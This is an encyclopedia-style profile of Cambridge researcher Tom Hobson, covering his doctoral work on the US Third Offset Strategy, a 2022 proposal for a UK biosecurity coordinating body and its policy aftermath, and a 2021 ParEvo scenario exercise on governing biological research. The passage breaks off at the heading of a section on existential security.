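# Tom Hobson's work on biosecurity and existential risk at Cambridge

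## Hobson's training, doctorate and post at Cambridge

Tom Hobson is a scholar of international relations and of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. By late 2021 he was a research associate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He studies how states, armed forces and scientists imagine and try to govern new technologies, especially biotechnology. He also writes about the politics of existential risk as an academic subject.

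### Basic terms and institutions

An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically destroy humanity's potential. The second kind includes futures that people survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, trace the idea to the early twenty-first century and point to a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An academic field, Existential Risk Studies, has since developed around the idea.

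CSER is one of that field's main centres. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded it to study such risks and ways of reducing them. According to CSER's *About us* page, the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015 and the full-time team later grew to fourteen. Its researchers work on biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence and the management of extreme technological risk in general. Since 2023 CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

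Biosecurity means protection against harm from biological agents, whether the harm is natural, accidental or deliberate. Examples include a new strain of influenza, a laboratory leak and an anthrax attack. Much of the response is the same for all three (surveillance, diagnostics, vaccines), but prevention differs a good deal. Some writers use "biosecurity" only for protection against deliberate misuse and "biosafety" for protection against accidents. In *The Era of Global Risk*, a collection of essays on existential and global catastrophic risk, Kelsey Lane Warmbrod, Kobi Leins and Nancy Connell discuss both, along with "dual use", the problem that the same research can serve peaceful and hostile ends.

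Dual use also explains why the main treaty in this area, the Biological Weapons Convention, defines violations by purpose and has no fixed list of forbidden organisms. The convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. A state may grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it grows the same bacterium to make a weapon. The convention has no inspectorate to check which a state is doing.

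Hobson has also contributed to a number of projects at BioRISC, the Biosecurity Research Initiative at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, according to his CSER profile. BioRISC dates from 2019 and exists to link science and policy. It is separate from CSER, though several people work with both.

### From Glasgow to Bath

The fullest account of Hobson's education and career is an undated interview with CSER. He took his first degree in Glasgow, in the history and politics of Central and Eastern Europe. He then worked briefly, and by his own account "rather unhappily", in corporate sales, before teaching English overseas and doing communications and fundraising for charities. He was also involved in political activism and organising throughout. He gives no dates for any of this.

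He returned to the University of Glasgow for a part-time MSc in Global Security, where he says he became fascinated by the idea that technologies are "always more than just tools or instruments". On this view, a device reflects the political setting that produced it and someone's idea of how things ought to be.

His master's dissertation was about biopolitics and the rise of biometrics in warfare during the War on Terror. Scholars associate the term "biopolitics" above all with Michel Foucault and use it for the exercise of power over the bodies and lives of a population. Biometrics is a good example, since American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of faces on a large scale and checked the people they met against the resulting databases. One can ask who decided that a whole population should be searchable, and what happens to a village when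 a database entry settles who counts as a suspect, rather than treat the scanners as neutral tools for identifying people. Hobson's later work asks such questions about other technologies.

He then moved to the University of Bath for a doctorate in its Department of Politics, Languages and International Studies, where he belonged to a research centre on war and technology.

Hobson wrote his doctoral thesis on the Third Offset Strategy, an American defence programme. He seems to have learned about the dangers of biology through his work instead. He has been a consultant on what he calls more practical biosecurity projects, and his CSER profile lists jobs in policy, research and project assessment in biosecurity and synthetic biology (the design and construction of biological parts and organisms). Neither the clients nor the dates are public.

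### The doctorate: the Third Offset Strategy

In American defence language, an "offset" is a way to cancel an opponent's advantage without matching it. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to counter the Soviet bloc's larger armies. From the 1970s it turned to stealth aircraft, better sensors and precision-guided weapons. By the 2010s China and Russia had acquired similar technology, and American planners began to look for a third offset.

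Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel publicly launched the Third Offset strategy in November 2014, according to IRIS (2016), a French institute for international affairs. He gave a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California and sent senior defence officials a memorandum announcing a "Defense Innovation Initiative". The United States Studies Centre in Sydney describes three pressures behind the strategy in the Indo-Pacific: the spread of advanced missiles, submarines and satellites had raised the cost of any regional war, innovation had moved towards private firms and new centres of technology, and the defence budget was stagnating because Congress was divided. RAND (2021) classes the Third Offset as a "competitive strategy" in its history of the years 2014 to 2018.

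Hagel hoped for breakthroughs in robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. Biotechnology was not among the fields he named.

In his analysis, Hobson drew on Harvard STS scholar Sheila Jasanoff's concept of the sociotechnical imaginary. An imaginary is a vision of a desirable future that people think they can attain through science and technology. A vision counts as an imaginary only if a group shares it, institutions keep it stable over time, and people act it out in public through speeches, budgets, demonstrations and laws. Calling a future desirable also involves a judgement about how society should be.

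Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept in 2009 with a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American policy treated nuclear power as a dangerous force for a responsible state to contain, while in South Korea it stood for national development. These different visions helped to account for the two countries' different policies.

According to Hobson's own summary, the thesis examines how collective visions of future war, attainable through technology, form, persist and spread within the US Department of Defense, and how those visions "co-produce" particular projects and innovation programmes. "Co-production", another of Jasanoff's terms, means here that the visions and the programmes shape each other. When officials describe a future war, some present shortcoming looks urgent, and money and new offices follow. The resulting prototypes then make the imagined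 war look nearer and more certain, which strengthens the case for further funding.

Project Maven illustrates the point, though Hobson does not use it in his summary. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary and the Third Offset's leading advocate, set the project up by memorandum in April 2017. He argued that the department had to make better use of artificial intelligence and machine learning to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. Maven's first job was to apply computer vision to drone video, because the drones were recording far more than human analysts could watch. Training more analysts or collecting less video could also have addressed the problem. But software is the obvious solution if one already expects the next war to go to whichever side processes information fastest, and it got the money. In 2018 the Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center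 to spread such tools across the armed forces.

The same events could also be explained without the imaginary. The analysts were overwhelmed, image recognition had improved, and a sensible manager with no vision of future war might have bought the same software. Showing that the imaginary had an effect of its own would require evidence that officials dismissed alternatives because they did not fit it, or a comparison with another country that had the same glut of video and chose differently. Jasanoff and Kim's study includes this kind of comparison in its design. A study of a single defence department has to rely on internal documents, interviews or changes over time instead.

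It is unclear how Hobson dealt with this. Searches turn up no public record of his thesis, and his profiles do not list its exact title, year, supervisors or findings. This account therefore relies on his own summary, which covers the question and the approach but not the answer.

### From future war to biotechnology

At CSER Hobson turned to the same question about biological technologies. In the interview he describes research on how military and defence actors think about using these technologies in future warfare and national security. He wants to compare their ideas with those of scientific communities, and with how safety and security governance works in the field. A profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy describes this as work on "the militarisation of emerging technologies", particularly biological ones.

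The move makes sense because legality under the Biological Weapons Convention depends on purpose. What a defence ministry thinks biotechnology is *for* is therefore part of what the treaty has to regulate. The American programme Insect Allies, another example that is not Hobson's own, shows the difficulty. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched it in 2016 to fund work on insects that would carry gene-altering viruses to crops already growing in the field. DARPA presented this as a way to save harvests from drought or disease. In 2018, Guy Reeves and colleagues objected in the journal *Science* that the benefit to farmers was doubtful and that other countries could take the programme for an attempt to develop a biological weapon. DARPA rejected the charge. The dispute was largely about the technology's purpose, which an inventory of organisms and equipment would not have settled.

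Conventional assessments of biological threats focus on which hostile group could get hold of which agent, and how many people it might kill. Hobson also examines respectable institutions, including those that develop technology in the name of defence. According to his Centre for Science and Policy profile, he aims to better understand how innovation itself can produce, or reproduce, extreme technological risk. This is a useful addition because a state can alarm its rivals with a programme it sincerely regards as protective. Hobson says he is far more interested in what drives complex processes than in explaining how they may turn out, so his research is not the place to find probabilities or a ranking of threats. A minister deciding between vaccines and laboratory inspections would need other work as well.

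In his second strand of research at CSER, Hobson applies the same approach to the study of existential risk, examining the power relations that drive such risks and the politics of the discipline.

### Collaborators

Much of Hobson's Cambridge work is joint work, and a few names recur.

- Lalitha Sundaram, a senior research associate at CSER, writes on existential risk and the governance of science. Hobson and Sundaram (2023), in *Infographic*, set out trends in biological risk and its governance.
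- Lara Mani, also a senior research associate at CSER, works on natural catastrophes, especially volcanic eruptions. She is a co-author of the book chapter on ParEvo, the online storytelling method that Hobson and others used in a 2021 scenario exercise.
- SJ Beard, a philosopher and another author of the ParEvo chapter, was a senior research associate at CSER in January 2025. The Foresight Institute's *SJ Beard* page gives a more recent post as research affiliate at the Institute for Technology and Humanity.
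- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is a former executive director of CSER who now directs a programme on artificial intelligence. He was acting director when Hobson led the centre's 2022 evidence to the UK government on biological security, and he was one of its authors.
- William Sutherland of BioRISC, a conservation scientist who sits on CSER's advisory board, was another author of that evidence. CSER's *Global catastrophic biological risks* page also includes his survey of ways in which societies could slow the spread of respiratory viruses, with the virus behind COVID-19 as its case.

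### Appointment and present post

No public source gives the date on which Hobson joined CSER. In the interview he recommends a 2020 history of the field by Beard and Phil Torres, so the interview took place that year or later. He was a research associate by the time of the scenario exercise in late 2021. *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* (2022), by Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues, also describes him as a research associate in a footnote. These dates suggest that he was most likely appointed in 2020 or 2021.

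His role in 2026 is also uncertain. CSER's staff list included him as a research associate in January 2025, and his profile there gave the same title in February 2025, the last confirmed date. He was not among the members listed on the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* page in August 2026, which might suggest that he has left, but that list is unreliable. It still included Luke Kemp as a research associate, though CSER listed Kemp among its alumni by January 2025. Hobson is also absent from the academic staff on the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page of May 2026, but that page seems to leave out research associates.

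## The 2022 proposal for a UK biosecurity coordinating body

In March 2022 Hobson led a submission to the Cabinet Office, which was revising the UK's biological security strategy. He wrote it with ten researchers from Cambridge, Bath, Bradford and London Metropolitan University. They proposed a new national body that would coordinate biosecurity policy and regularly involve scientists, companies and civil society groups in making it.

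### From the 2018 strategy to the call for evidence

The *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2018), the country's first, brought together what government departments were already doing about pandemics, drug-resistant infections, animal and plant diseases, laboratory accidents and biological attacks. The strategy was poorly implemented. At a later hearing in Parliament, a questioner noted that its governance board had apparently met twice in two years. The National Security Council sub-committee that oversaw the board had ceased to exist in July 2019, because the government needed the capacity for Brexit. Opi Outhwaite, who gave expert evidence to Parliament, had seen very little of the strategy put into practice by the time COVID-19 arrived.

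Hobson had already given evidence on the subject. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy opened its *Biosecurity and human health* inquiry in 2019, a year after the strategy came out, and Edwards, Hobson and Roessing (2019) sent the committee evidence that September. The public record gives the title and authors but no summary of the argument. A University of Bath case study, *Engaging and informing a wider audience in contemporary Conflict and Security research*, lists the evidence among the sources for a free online biosecurity course with more than 2,700 users. It also cites the evidence alongside a project on what the response to chemical weapons in Syria could teach investigators of suspicious disease outbreaks, so the three authors may have discussed such investigations.

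The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated national centre for biosecurity in its December 2020 report. In its reply, which appears in the committee's *Biosecurity and national security* (2021), the government neither took up the idea nor flatly rejected it. It pointed to the new National Institute for Health Protection and said it was still working out where responsibility for biosecurity should sit. It also thought it unwise to commit to a new approach before learning all the lessons of the pandemic. In February 2022 the Cabinet Office invited evidence for a new strategy, and Hobson's group responded.

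### The proposed body

Hobson and colleagues argue that Britain had a large life sciences industry and a long record of diplomacy against biological weapons, but no national institution to lead on biosecurity policy and see it carried out. They propose a new body whose three initial tasks would be to develop policy and good practice for assessing security risks at every stage of a research project, to widen the involvement of academic and civil society groups, and to improve biosecurity education.

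They suggest five parts:

- A steering committee would lead the body and set up working groups on priority technologies or foreign policy aims.
- An administration and reporting body would run daily business and publish what the working groups produced.
- An assessment strategy working group, with senior representatives of the main interested parties and outside experts, would first draw up policy options. Later it might monitor how well the government was carrying out its strategy.
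- Emerging technology working groups would bring together technical experts and other representatives whom the steering committee had nominated.
- An industry and research outreach office would oversee education and work with universities, companies and civil society.

A hypothetical example, not from the submission, shows how the parts might fit together. Suppose a university laboratory finds a way to make long strands of DNA quickly and accurately on a benchtop machine. Vaccine researchers would welcome the method, but it might also let someone assemble a dangerous virus without ordering DNA from a company that checks its customers. Under the first task, the laboratory would consider misuse when it applied for funding, as results came in, and before it published or licensed the method.

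Meanwhile, the steering committee would learn of the method through a horizon scan (an organised search for early signs of important developments). It would convene DNA chemists, virologists, manufacturers and biosafety officers to find out how much skill the machine still required and whether it could screen out sequences from listed pathogens. The assessment strategy group would use their findings to draw up options, such as built-in screening software, checks on buyers or a licence for owners, and the outreach office would raise the matter with universities and firms. A minister or regulator would presumably then have to choose an option and enforce it, since the proposed structure doesn't give the body that power.

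### How the plan differs from earlier ones

The submission cites earlier calls for a national centre, including the parliamentary committee's plan and *Future Proof*, a 2021 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Future Proof* proposed a National Centre for Biosecurity to prevent and prepare for large-scale biological threats, whatever their origin. Hobson and his co-authors also support a central organisation, but they put more weight on people outside government and on continuous assessment of new technology. They want biological risks fed into the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified account of the most serious dangers to the country, and they consider education and a better understanding of biological technologies equally urgent.

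The 2022 proposal differs less from the parliamentary plan than it suggests. It describes the committee's recommendation as focused on biosafety standards, disease surveillance and the national risk assessment. But the full text, as the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy reprinted it, would also have the centre assess emerging life science technologies and exchange staff with universities and industry.

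The main difference is membership. The committee wanted a government body that could borrow outside experts, whereas Hobson and colleagues wanted members from across government, the political parties and wider civil society, who would exercise "collective oversight of both policy and practice". Outsiders would judge policy as well as supply facts for it. This fits Hobson's interest in the assumptions behind security programmes, but the paper had eleven authors, so it is hard to say which ideas were his.

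### Horizon scanning, training and oversight

Regular horizon scanning would be a core activity of the new body. The researchers recommend methods based on the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert studies a question and gives a private estimate, the group discusses its reasons, everyone estimates again in private, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. The private rounds make it harder for one confident speaker to sway the rest. The researchers also advise using a diverse panel and perhaps a "red team", whose members try to think as an adversary would. By 2022 the Cambridge researchers had run 26 horizon scans on subjects ranging from bioengineering to invasive species.

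They pair this with solution scanning, in which researchers list the possible responses to a problem before anyone chooses among them. Sutherland's survey of ways to slow respiratory viruses is an example. They would also collect the existing evidence on matters such as laboratory safety, as BioRISC researchers had already done for managing farmland and wetlands.

The case for these tools is plausible but weakly supported. The authors say they believe their methods substantially improve risk assessment and planning, but they don't compare decisions made with and without a scan. Several of them also developed or used the methods they recommend. Government scientists were already doing horizon scans, as ministers had told the parliamentary committee in 2021, so any gain would have to come from wider participation and from someone acting on the results.

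On training, Hobson and colleagues rely heavily on a draft World Health Organization framework, according to which many practising scientists lack basic awareness that others could misuse their work. They concede that no large systematic survey supports this view, only many smaller projects since 2005. This is a weakness, because small projects may reach an unrepresentative set of scientists, and without a baseline nobody could tell whether a national training programme had worked. The draft also lists a lack of incentives as a cause. A researcher may know that a result could be misused and still publish it because careers depend on publication, and a course would not change that.

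The authors favour active learning over lectures. They acknowledge that training Britain's many thousands of life scientists would take long-term resources "well beyond anything that has been envisaged to date", but they give no estimate of the cost.

The plan involves industry because companies make DNA to order and design organisms for customers they may never meet, so overseeing these companies could reach many laboratories at once. The submission suggests working through trade networks, including a Scottish-based innovation centre for industrial biotechnology that could teach its members about biosecurity and export controls. It also suggests using "responsible research and innovation", a movement that brings social and ethical questions into scientific projects. British funders had embraced the movement, but according to the submission it rarely addressed biosecurity explicitly.

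The 2022 proposal treats community biology laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies, as potential partners. The authors see a good deal of new thinking about safe practice in these laboratories, including a biosafety and biosecurity manual written by community members, though many people assume the laboratories are dangerous. Registration with the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, seemed to be these groups' only formal contact with British policy.

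The advice on defence technology comes closest to Hobson's doctoral subject. The authors want risk assessment from the earliest stages of developing and buying new systems, and accountability for high technology throughout its life, particularly in military hands. They also want regulation, auditing and support for academic research, so that outsiders can hold developers to account. They cover all this in only a few lines, citing works on general subjects such as scientific responsibility and ways of estimating existential hazards. They do not explain who would audit a classified programme, which seems the hardest part.

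### Could such a body act?

A body with so many members might talk at length without deciding much. Some respondents to the Cabinet Office's call had similar doubts about any single accountable role or body for biological threats. According to the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), a summary of the 61 responses, 54% of respondents did not answer the question and 31% supported the idea, which was about two thirds of those who did answer. Others feared more bureaucracy, too much attention to one kind of risk, or diluted expertise, and suggested strengthening existing systems.

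Hobson and colleagues partly answer the concern about speed. They argue that policymakers tend to react to events, and that a fixed rulebook soon goes out of date. Standing groups that follow a technology for years should have advice ready when it matures, and the steering committee could convene a temporary group to handle an unexpected development. This is a reasonable answer for the slow work of prevention. It would not help much in an outbreak, when decisions may have to come within hours, but the authors do not propose that the body manage emergencies.

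They say less about the body's authority. They call it a coordinating institution for implementation, but their verbs are mostly "develop", "encourage" and "engage", and they propose no legal powers, budget or responsible minister. They present the structure as one of many possible forms, meant to stimulate discussion. The fate of the 2018 strategy suggests that this gap matters. Ministers let the governance board lapse, and they could ignore an advisory body just as easily. Regular public progress reports from an independent group would at least have made the neglect harder to miss. The proposal suggests a later monitoring role for the assessment strategy group, which might have had that effect.

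### British policy from 2023 to 2026

Hobson and Sundaram published their infographic on trends and governance in biological risk on 17 February 2023, while the government was still writing its new strategy. The government published the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023) on 12 June. Ministers promised a lead minister who would report to Parliament, a coordination unit in the Cabinet Office and a Biosecurity Leadership Council for talks with industry and academia. They accepted the need for central coordination but divided the work among several bodies, mostly inside government. They also promised to take account of climate change and the links between human, animal, plant and environmental health, another of the submission's main themes.

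Hobson and Sundaram joined Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) in writing a reply that week, *Response to the UK Government’s refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*. They welcomed the new leadership arrangements, the council and an external advisory board with an audit role. They asked for measurable targets for each of the strategy's 15 outcomes, more detail on regulation and a clear way to find experts, including social scientists. They also recommended horizon scanning and solution scanning for the annual forecast that ministers had promised. They could not tell whether the £1.5 billion a year that the government had announced was new money.

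Rose and colleagues say they contributed through the call for evidence and later round tables, and several commitments reflected their organisations' recommendations. But they trace the idea behind the council to evidence from 2019, when Nelson (2019) proposed a leadership council and a national centre to the parliamentary inquiry. Many people were asking for similar things, so none of this shows that the 2022 submission changed policy.

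McFadden (2024), then the minister responsible, told Parliament that the new Labour government had adopted the strategy. By then the Leadership Council had a narrower brief. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), it had become the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, with members from industry, academia and think tanks, and had met six times by July 2025. On the panel's recommendation, the science department published guidance on screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA for dangerous sequences and suspicious customers.

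That guidance is a fair test of what an advisory group can do. The panel gave advice and a department acted on it, but compliance was voluntary. According to the UK Government's July 2026 implementation report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, officials had since surveyed how widely people were using the guidance. Ministers had not yet decided whether to give it legal force and planned to look at options for legislation on the strategy's recommendations "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

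Britain is also building a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, at a cost of more than £1.83 billion. The network consists of laboratories, including those for animal and plant health at Weybridge and for defence science at Porton Down. Despite its name, it is not the centre that the parliamentary committee or Hobson's group had in mind.

Progress on the submission's other requests was uneven. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, revised its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*, which covers dual-use work and accidental releases. The revised policy also sets out what the funder expects of the people and organisations it funds, which is close to the project assessment that Hobson's group wanted. Because a funder can attach conditions to its grants, the policy may have more force than an advisory body's guidance, but it does not cover privately funded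 work.

Horizon scanning became one of the advisory panel's jobs. The two implementation reports do not list the annual forecast, which ministers had hoped to publish in redacted form. They do describe a working Biothreats Radar, a tool that 14 departments and agencies use to follow current outbreaks.

For the year from July 2026, the UK Government planned to help shape a doctoral training programme in biosecurity and to run projects for school pupils and NATO staff, but it listed no general training for life scientists. A survey of 3,000 British adults had covered public attitudes to engineering biology, but it added nothing to what was known in 2022 about scientists' awareness. Community laboratories and lifelong accountability for military technology do not appear in either implementation report. However, some work under the strategy is secret, so the defence ministry may have done more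 on accountability than the public can see.

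## The 2021 scenario exercise on governing biological research

In November 2021, four months before the submission to the Cabinet Office, Hobson and Lara Mani ran an online scenario exercise, "Future Pathways for Governing Biological Research". Eleven experts wrote branching stories about how the world might manage, or mismanage, the risks of biological research over the following four years. Hobson, the subject specialist, recruited the experts. Mani was interested in whether the method worked better or worse than role-playing games for exploring possible futures.

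Rick Davies, an independent evaluation consultant in Cambridge, designed the method, ParEvo. He is also the lead author of the two main accounts of the exercise. *ParEvo* (Davies, Hobson and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the journal *Evaluation*, and *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo* (Davies, Beard and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter version in an anthology that Hobson co-edited. The *Evaluation* article discloses that CSER paid Davies for technical advice during the exercise.

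### How ParEvo works

The idea goes back to Davies's doctoral research in the 1990s on how aid organisations in Bangladesh learn. He first tried it in a Welsh classroom (Davies 2020, *ParEvo*) and had a web version built in 2019. It borrows from evolution in that people produce variations on a story, select some of them and build on those.

1. The facilitator writes an opening paragraph, or "seed".
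2. Each participant adds a paragraph about what happens next. Everyone writes separately, and nobody sees the other additions until all are in.
3. Participants read the new paragraphs, which carry no names. Each person picks one, possibly their own, and continues it.
4. The group repeats the third step for a set number of rounds. If nobody continues a paragraph, that branch is "extinct" and nobody can return to it.
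5. At the end, participants pick out the surviving storylines that they find most likely, least likely, most desirable and least desirable.

Only the facilitator can see who wrote what, which should make it easier to pass over a famous colleague's paragraph. The facilitator still has a good deal of influence, because they choose the participants, write the seed and give new guidance before each round.

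In an invented example with three participants and two rounds, the seed is that a university laboratory cannot find a vial of modified influenza virus. In the first round, Ana writes that health ministers agree on an international register of high-risk laboratories. Ben writes that the university hides the loss until a journalist finds out. Chloe writes that universities rush to buy software for tracking their samples.

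In the second round, Ana continues Ben's story by having the scandal lead parliament to create an inspectorate. Ben continues his own paragraph differently, with a ban that drives the research abroad. Chloe continues Ana's story about the register and has two large countries refuse to join. Nobody continues Chloe's software story, so it goes extinct. That leaves three storylines, two of which share Ben's paragraph about the cover-up. In the final step, Ben might choose the ban as the most desirable outcome and Chloe as the least desirable.

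In a Delphi survey, probably the best-known way to question experts about the future, a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone a summary of the group's answers, so opinions tend to converge. The IDEA procedure that Hobson's group recommended in 2022 is similar. Suppose three experts put the chance of a laboratory-caused outbreak within four years at 5%, 20% and 60%. A Delphi organiser would ask them to reconsider in light of the group's answers and hope for a narrower range. In ParEvo, the expert who said 60% could write the outbreak into a story and keep it going even if nobody else wanted to. This protects minority views but gives no estimate of how likely the outbreak is.

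### The 2021 and 2022 exercises in numbers

CSER used ParEvo again in spring 2022, this time to explore the future of Existential Risk Studies. SJ Beard ran the exercise with ten visiting researchers, most of them early in their careers. They met every day but wrote their paragraphs separately and anonymously, whereas Hobson's experts first met as a group after they had judged the storylines.

| | 2021: biological research | 2022: Existential Risk Studies |
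|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 10 |
| Rounds | 8 | 8 |
| Expected paragraphs | 88 | 80 |
| Share written | 93% | 96% |
| Surviving storylines | 11 | 9 |
| Extinct storylines | 20 | 25 |
| First-round branches that survived | 4 | 2 |
| Links between surviving storylines | 53 | 30 |
| Possible pairings that occurred | 61% | 70% |

The expected number of paragraphs is the number of participants times the number of rounds, and the share actually written measures how well participants kept up. Both groups did well, though participation fell to six of Hobson's eleven experts at its lowest. For the 2021 exercise, the article reports 80 paragraphs, which is 91% of the expected 88, while the chapter gives 93%.

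Every paragraph in the last round ends a surviving storyline, so the eleven surviving storylines reflect only how many people wrote in that round. They could all have been continuing the same story.

The number of surviving first-round branches is more useful. In 2021, four of the experts' original continuations of the seed still had descendants at the end, compared with two in 2022. The number of links, the lines in the tree diagram that join one paragraph to the next, adds detail because it is higher when storylines separate early and run independently. In the invented example, five links connect the three storylines, and there would have been six if each person had continued a different opening. The 2022 exercise had fewer surviving storylines and also fewer links per storyline, about 3.3 compared with 4.8 in 2021, which means its stories shared more of their text.

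Davies and colleagues write that the variety of stories fell so far after the fourth round in 2022 that the facilitator feared only one original storyline would be left. Beard considered steering the participants away from it but did not, and the remaining stories branched out again.

The last row of the table gives the percentage of possible combinations of participants' ideas that took place. Davies regards each participant as a set of ideas, so when Ana continues Ben's paragraph, two sets combine. The article defines the number of possible combinations as the number of participants squared, with fewer possible if there are too few rounds or people miss some. Ten participants would give 100 combinations, and 70% of those is 70. But at most 68 paragraphs in the 2022 exercise continued an earlier paragraph by a participant, so the published percentages must use a reduced total. Neither account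 gives the reduced totals, so the gap between 61% and 70% is hard to interpret.

These measures also conflict. The 2022 group mixed its members' ideas more and abandoned more storylines, which the article takes as a sign of a slightly more exploratory search, but its final stories were more alike. In the later chapter, Davies and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison because participants could not see each other's choices, so they did not know whether they were all continuing the same paragraph.

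### What the experts wrote

No public copy of the 2021 storylines seems to exist. According to both accounts, Hobson, Mani and Beard planned further papers, but none on the content of this exercise has turned up. Hobson, Mani and Davies discussed the exercise at a webinar in April 2022, announced in CEDIL's *The collaborative exploration of alternative futures* (2022), so people who attended may know more.

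The chapter shows the ParEvo screen with the contributors' text blurred and states that the privacy policy limits publication of the text of any exercise. However, under ParEvo's *Privacy Policy & Limitation of Liability*, facilitators decide how to use the text of their own exercises. Hobson and Mani could probably have released the 2021 storylines, unless they had promised the experts confidentiality, which would be understandable given the subject. Other facilitators have published more. Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, summarise the 2022 stories and give full results in an appendix. Davies (2024), in *Integrating foresight and evaluation*, reports that the storylines of an exercise on the future of civil society are also online.

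Most public information about the 2021 stories comes from a survey of the participants and from the facilitators' analysis. The stories ran to about 12,000 words and mentioned 30 countries and more than 80 organisations. Hobson and Mani sorted the material into 18 themes and compared how often different causes of change came up, but the article does not give the results.

In the survey, participants divided the surviving storylines into two piles and explained the most important difference between them. Two separated stories of real progress from stories of little progress. Others contrasted international negotiation with domestic regulation, working alliances with broken ones, or new approaches with a return to old ones that had already failed. One distinguished change caused by outside shocks from change that came from within. These answers suggest that the experts wrote a lot about institutions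 and diplomacy, but they do not show which policies worked in the stories or why.

Participants also listed what had surprised them. Two mentioned assassinations of politicians, and two mentioned conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Other surprises were the return of smallpox, the focus on the United States, and a new pandemic by 2023 that began with misused research.

Some were surprised that nobody had written about the collapse of the Biological Weapons Convention, or about what would follow if the world failed to improve its management of biological risks. The omission is odd because the exercise was about mismanagement. The four-year limit may explain part of it, since neglect can take longer than that to cause a disaster. But the 2022 stories had a similar gap. Six of the ten catastrophe researchers were surprised that no major catastrophe had occurred in them. Perhaps a story about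 a catastrophe is hard to continue in one paragraph, or perhaps people prefer to write about the organisations they know.

### What the exercise can show

The measures in the table describe the variety of the stories and don't measure their accuracy. They capture variety only roughly because they depend on the shape of the tree. Two storylines that separate in the first round count as far apart even if both end with the same treaty. The measures also treat storylines that share seven paragraphs as close, even if one ends in a pandemic and the other in a vaccine. Reading the stories would show how much they differ, but outsiders cannot read the 2021 text.

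The judgements of likelihood are similarly limited because participants chose the most and least likely of the surviving storylines, so one could be rated "most likely" even if everyone thought it improbable. In both exercises, every surviving storyline was picked by at least one participant for something, and some received opposite verdicts. There were three such contradictions in 2021, two of them about desirability, and four in 2022, three about likelihood.

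These disagreements matter for planning. Davies and his co-authors suggest, for example, trying to prevent likely but undesirable futures and to bring about desirable but unlikely ones, but nobody can apply that advice to a future that some experts want and others dread. The article acknowledges that the group has to resolve such differences first. In 2021 the experts discussed them only as part of a broader meeting.

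Hobson chose the eleven participants himself, and so small a group cannot represent everyone with a stake in biological research. He had good reason to want specialists, who know how laboratory inspections and treaty meetings work, but specialists may share blind spots. The public accounts do not give the participants' names, countries or fields, so readers cannot tell whether the focus on the United States reflects real conditions or the choice of participants. Running the exercise with a second group and the same seed would have helped to show how much depended on who took part.

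The authors answer the complaint about accuracy by saying that they want to prepare participants for a range of futures, not predict one, since nobody can know more than part of what is coming. On this view, the story of misused research causing a pandemic by 2023 would still have been useful if it had led someone to plan for one, even though no such pandemic occurred.

This is a fair reply, but evaluators can also test readiness. Davies accepts this in his 2024 paper, arguing that they need not wait decades for a crisis because they can check earlier results, such as whether participants think differently afterwards or change their plans. One could also have two similar groups of officials, only one of which had already used ParEvo, manage an unexpected outbreak in a simulation. Nobody seems to have tried this. According to the description of the method that Davies maintains, no outsider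 had evaluated ParEvo by April 2022.

The best evidence for the method so far is that almost all participants in both exercises found something surprising in the stories. This suggests that it showed them possibilities they would not have thought of alone, but not that it prepared them for those possibilities. On average, participants also rated their enjoyment above the midpoint of the scale, but CSER warns future users that taking part can be stressful and time-consuming.

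The exercise may be better evidence about the experts than about the future. CSER's guide to the tool similarly notes that the stories provide information about participants' beliefs and priorities. In 2022, for instance, the theme that best predicted a storyline's survival was individual researchers bringing about change, and the people choosing were researchers. Using ParEvo this way would suit Hobson's interest in sociotechnical imaginaries, since it shows which futures a group of experts finds worth continuing. A small group of specialists is less of a problem for that purpose, provided that nobody takes its views for those of the whole field. But the analysis would depend on both the text and the reasons for people's choices, and Davies notes that ParEvo exercises have paid relatively little attention to those reasons.

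Nobody has established that the 2021 exercise affected policy. Facilitators do not have to tell Davies what happens after an exercise, and neither the article nor the chapter reports that this one changed a decision about biological research. Hobson and colleagues listed foresight methods among their areas of expertise in the evidence they sent to the Cabinet Office the following March. Running the exercise may well have informed that advice, but this does not show that any of the recommendations came from it.

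## The critique of existential security and Hobson's views on technology

Hobson's evidence to the Cabinet Office and his scenario exercise both started from the view that biological risks need better governance. In September 2023, he and Olaf Corry, a professor of global security challenges at the University of Leeds, published a short article in *Global Policy* on the more basic question of what happens to politics when people treat dangers to humanity as a matter of security. They were responding to a 2020 proposal by Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations who had died in March 2023, and the journal published their article alongside other tributes to him.

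### Sears's proposal

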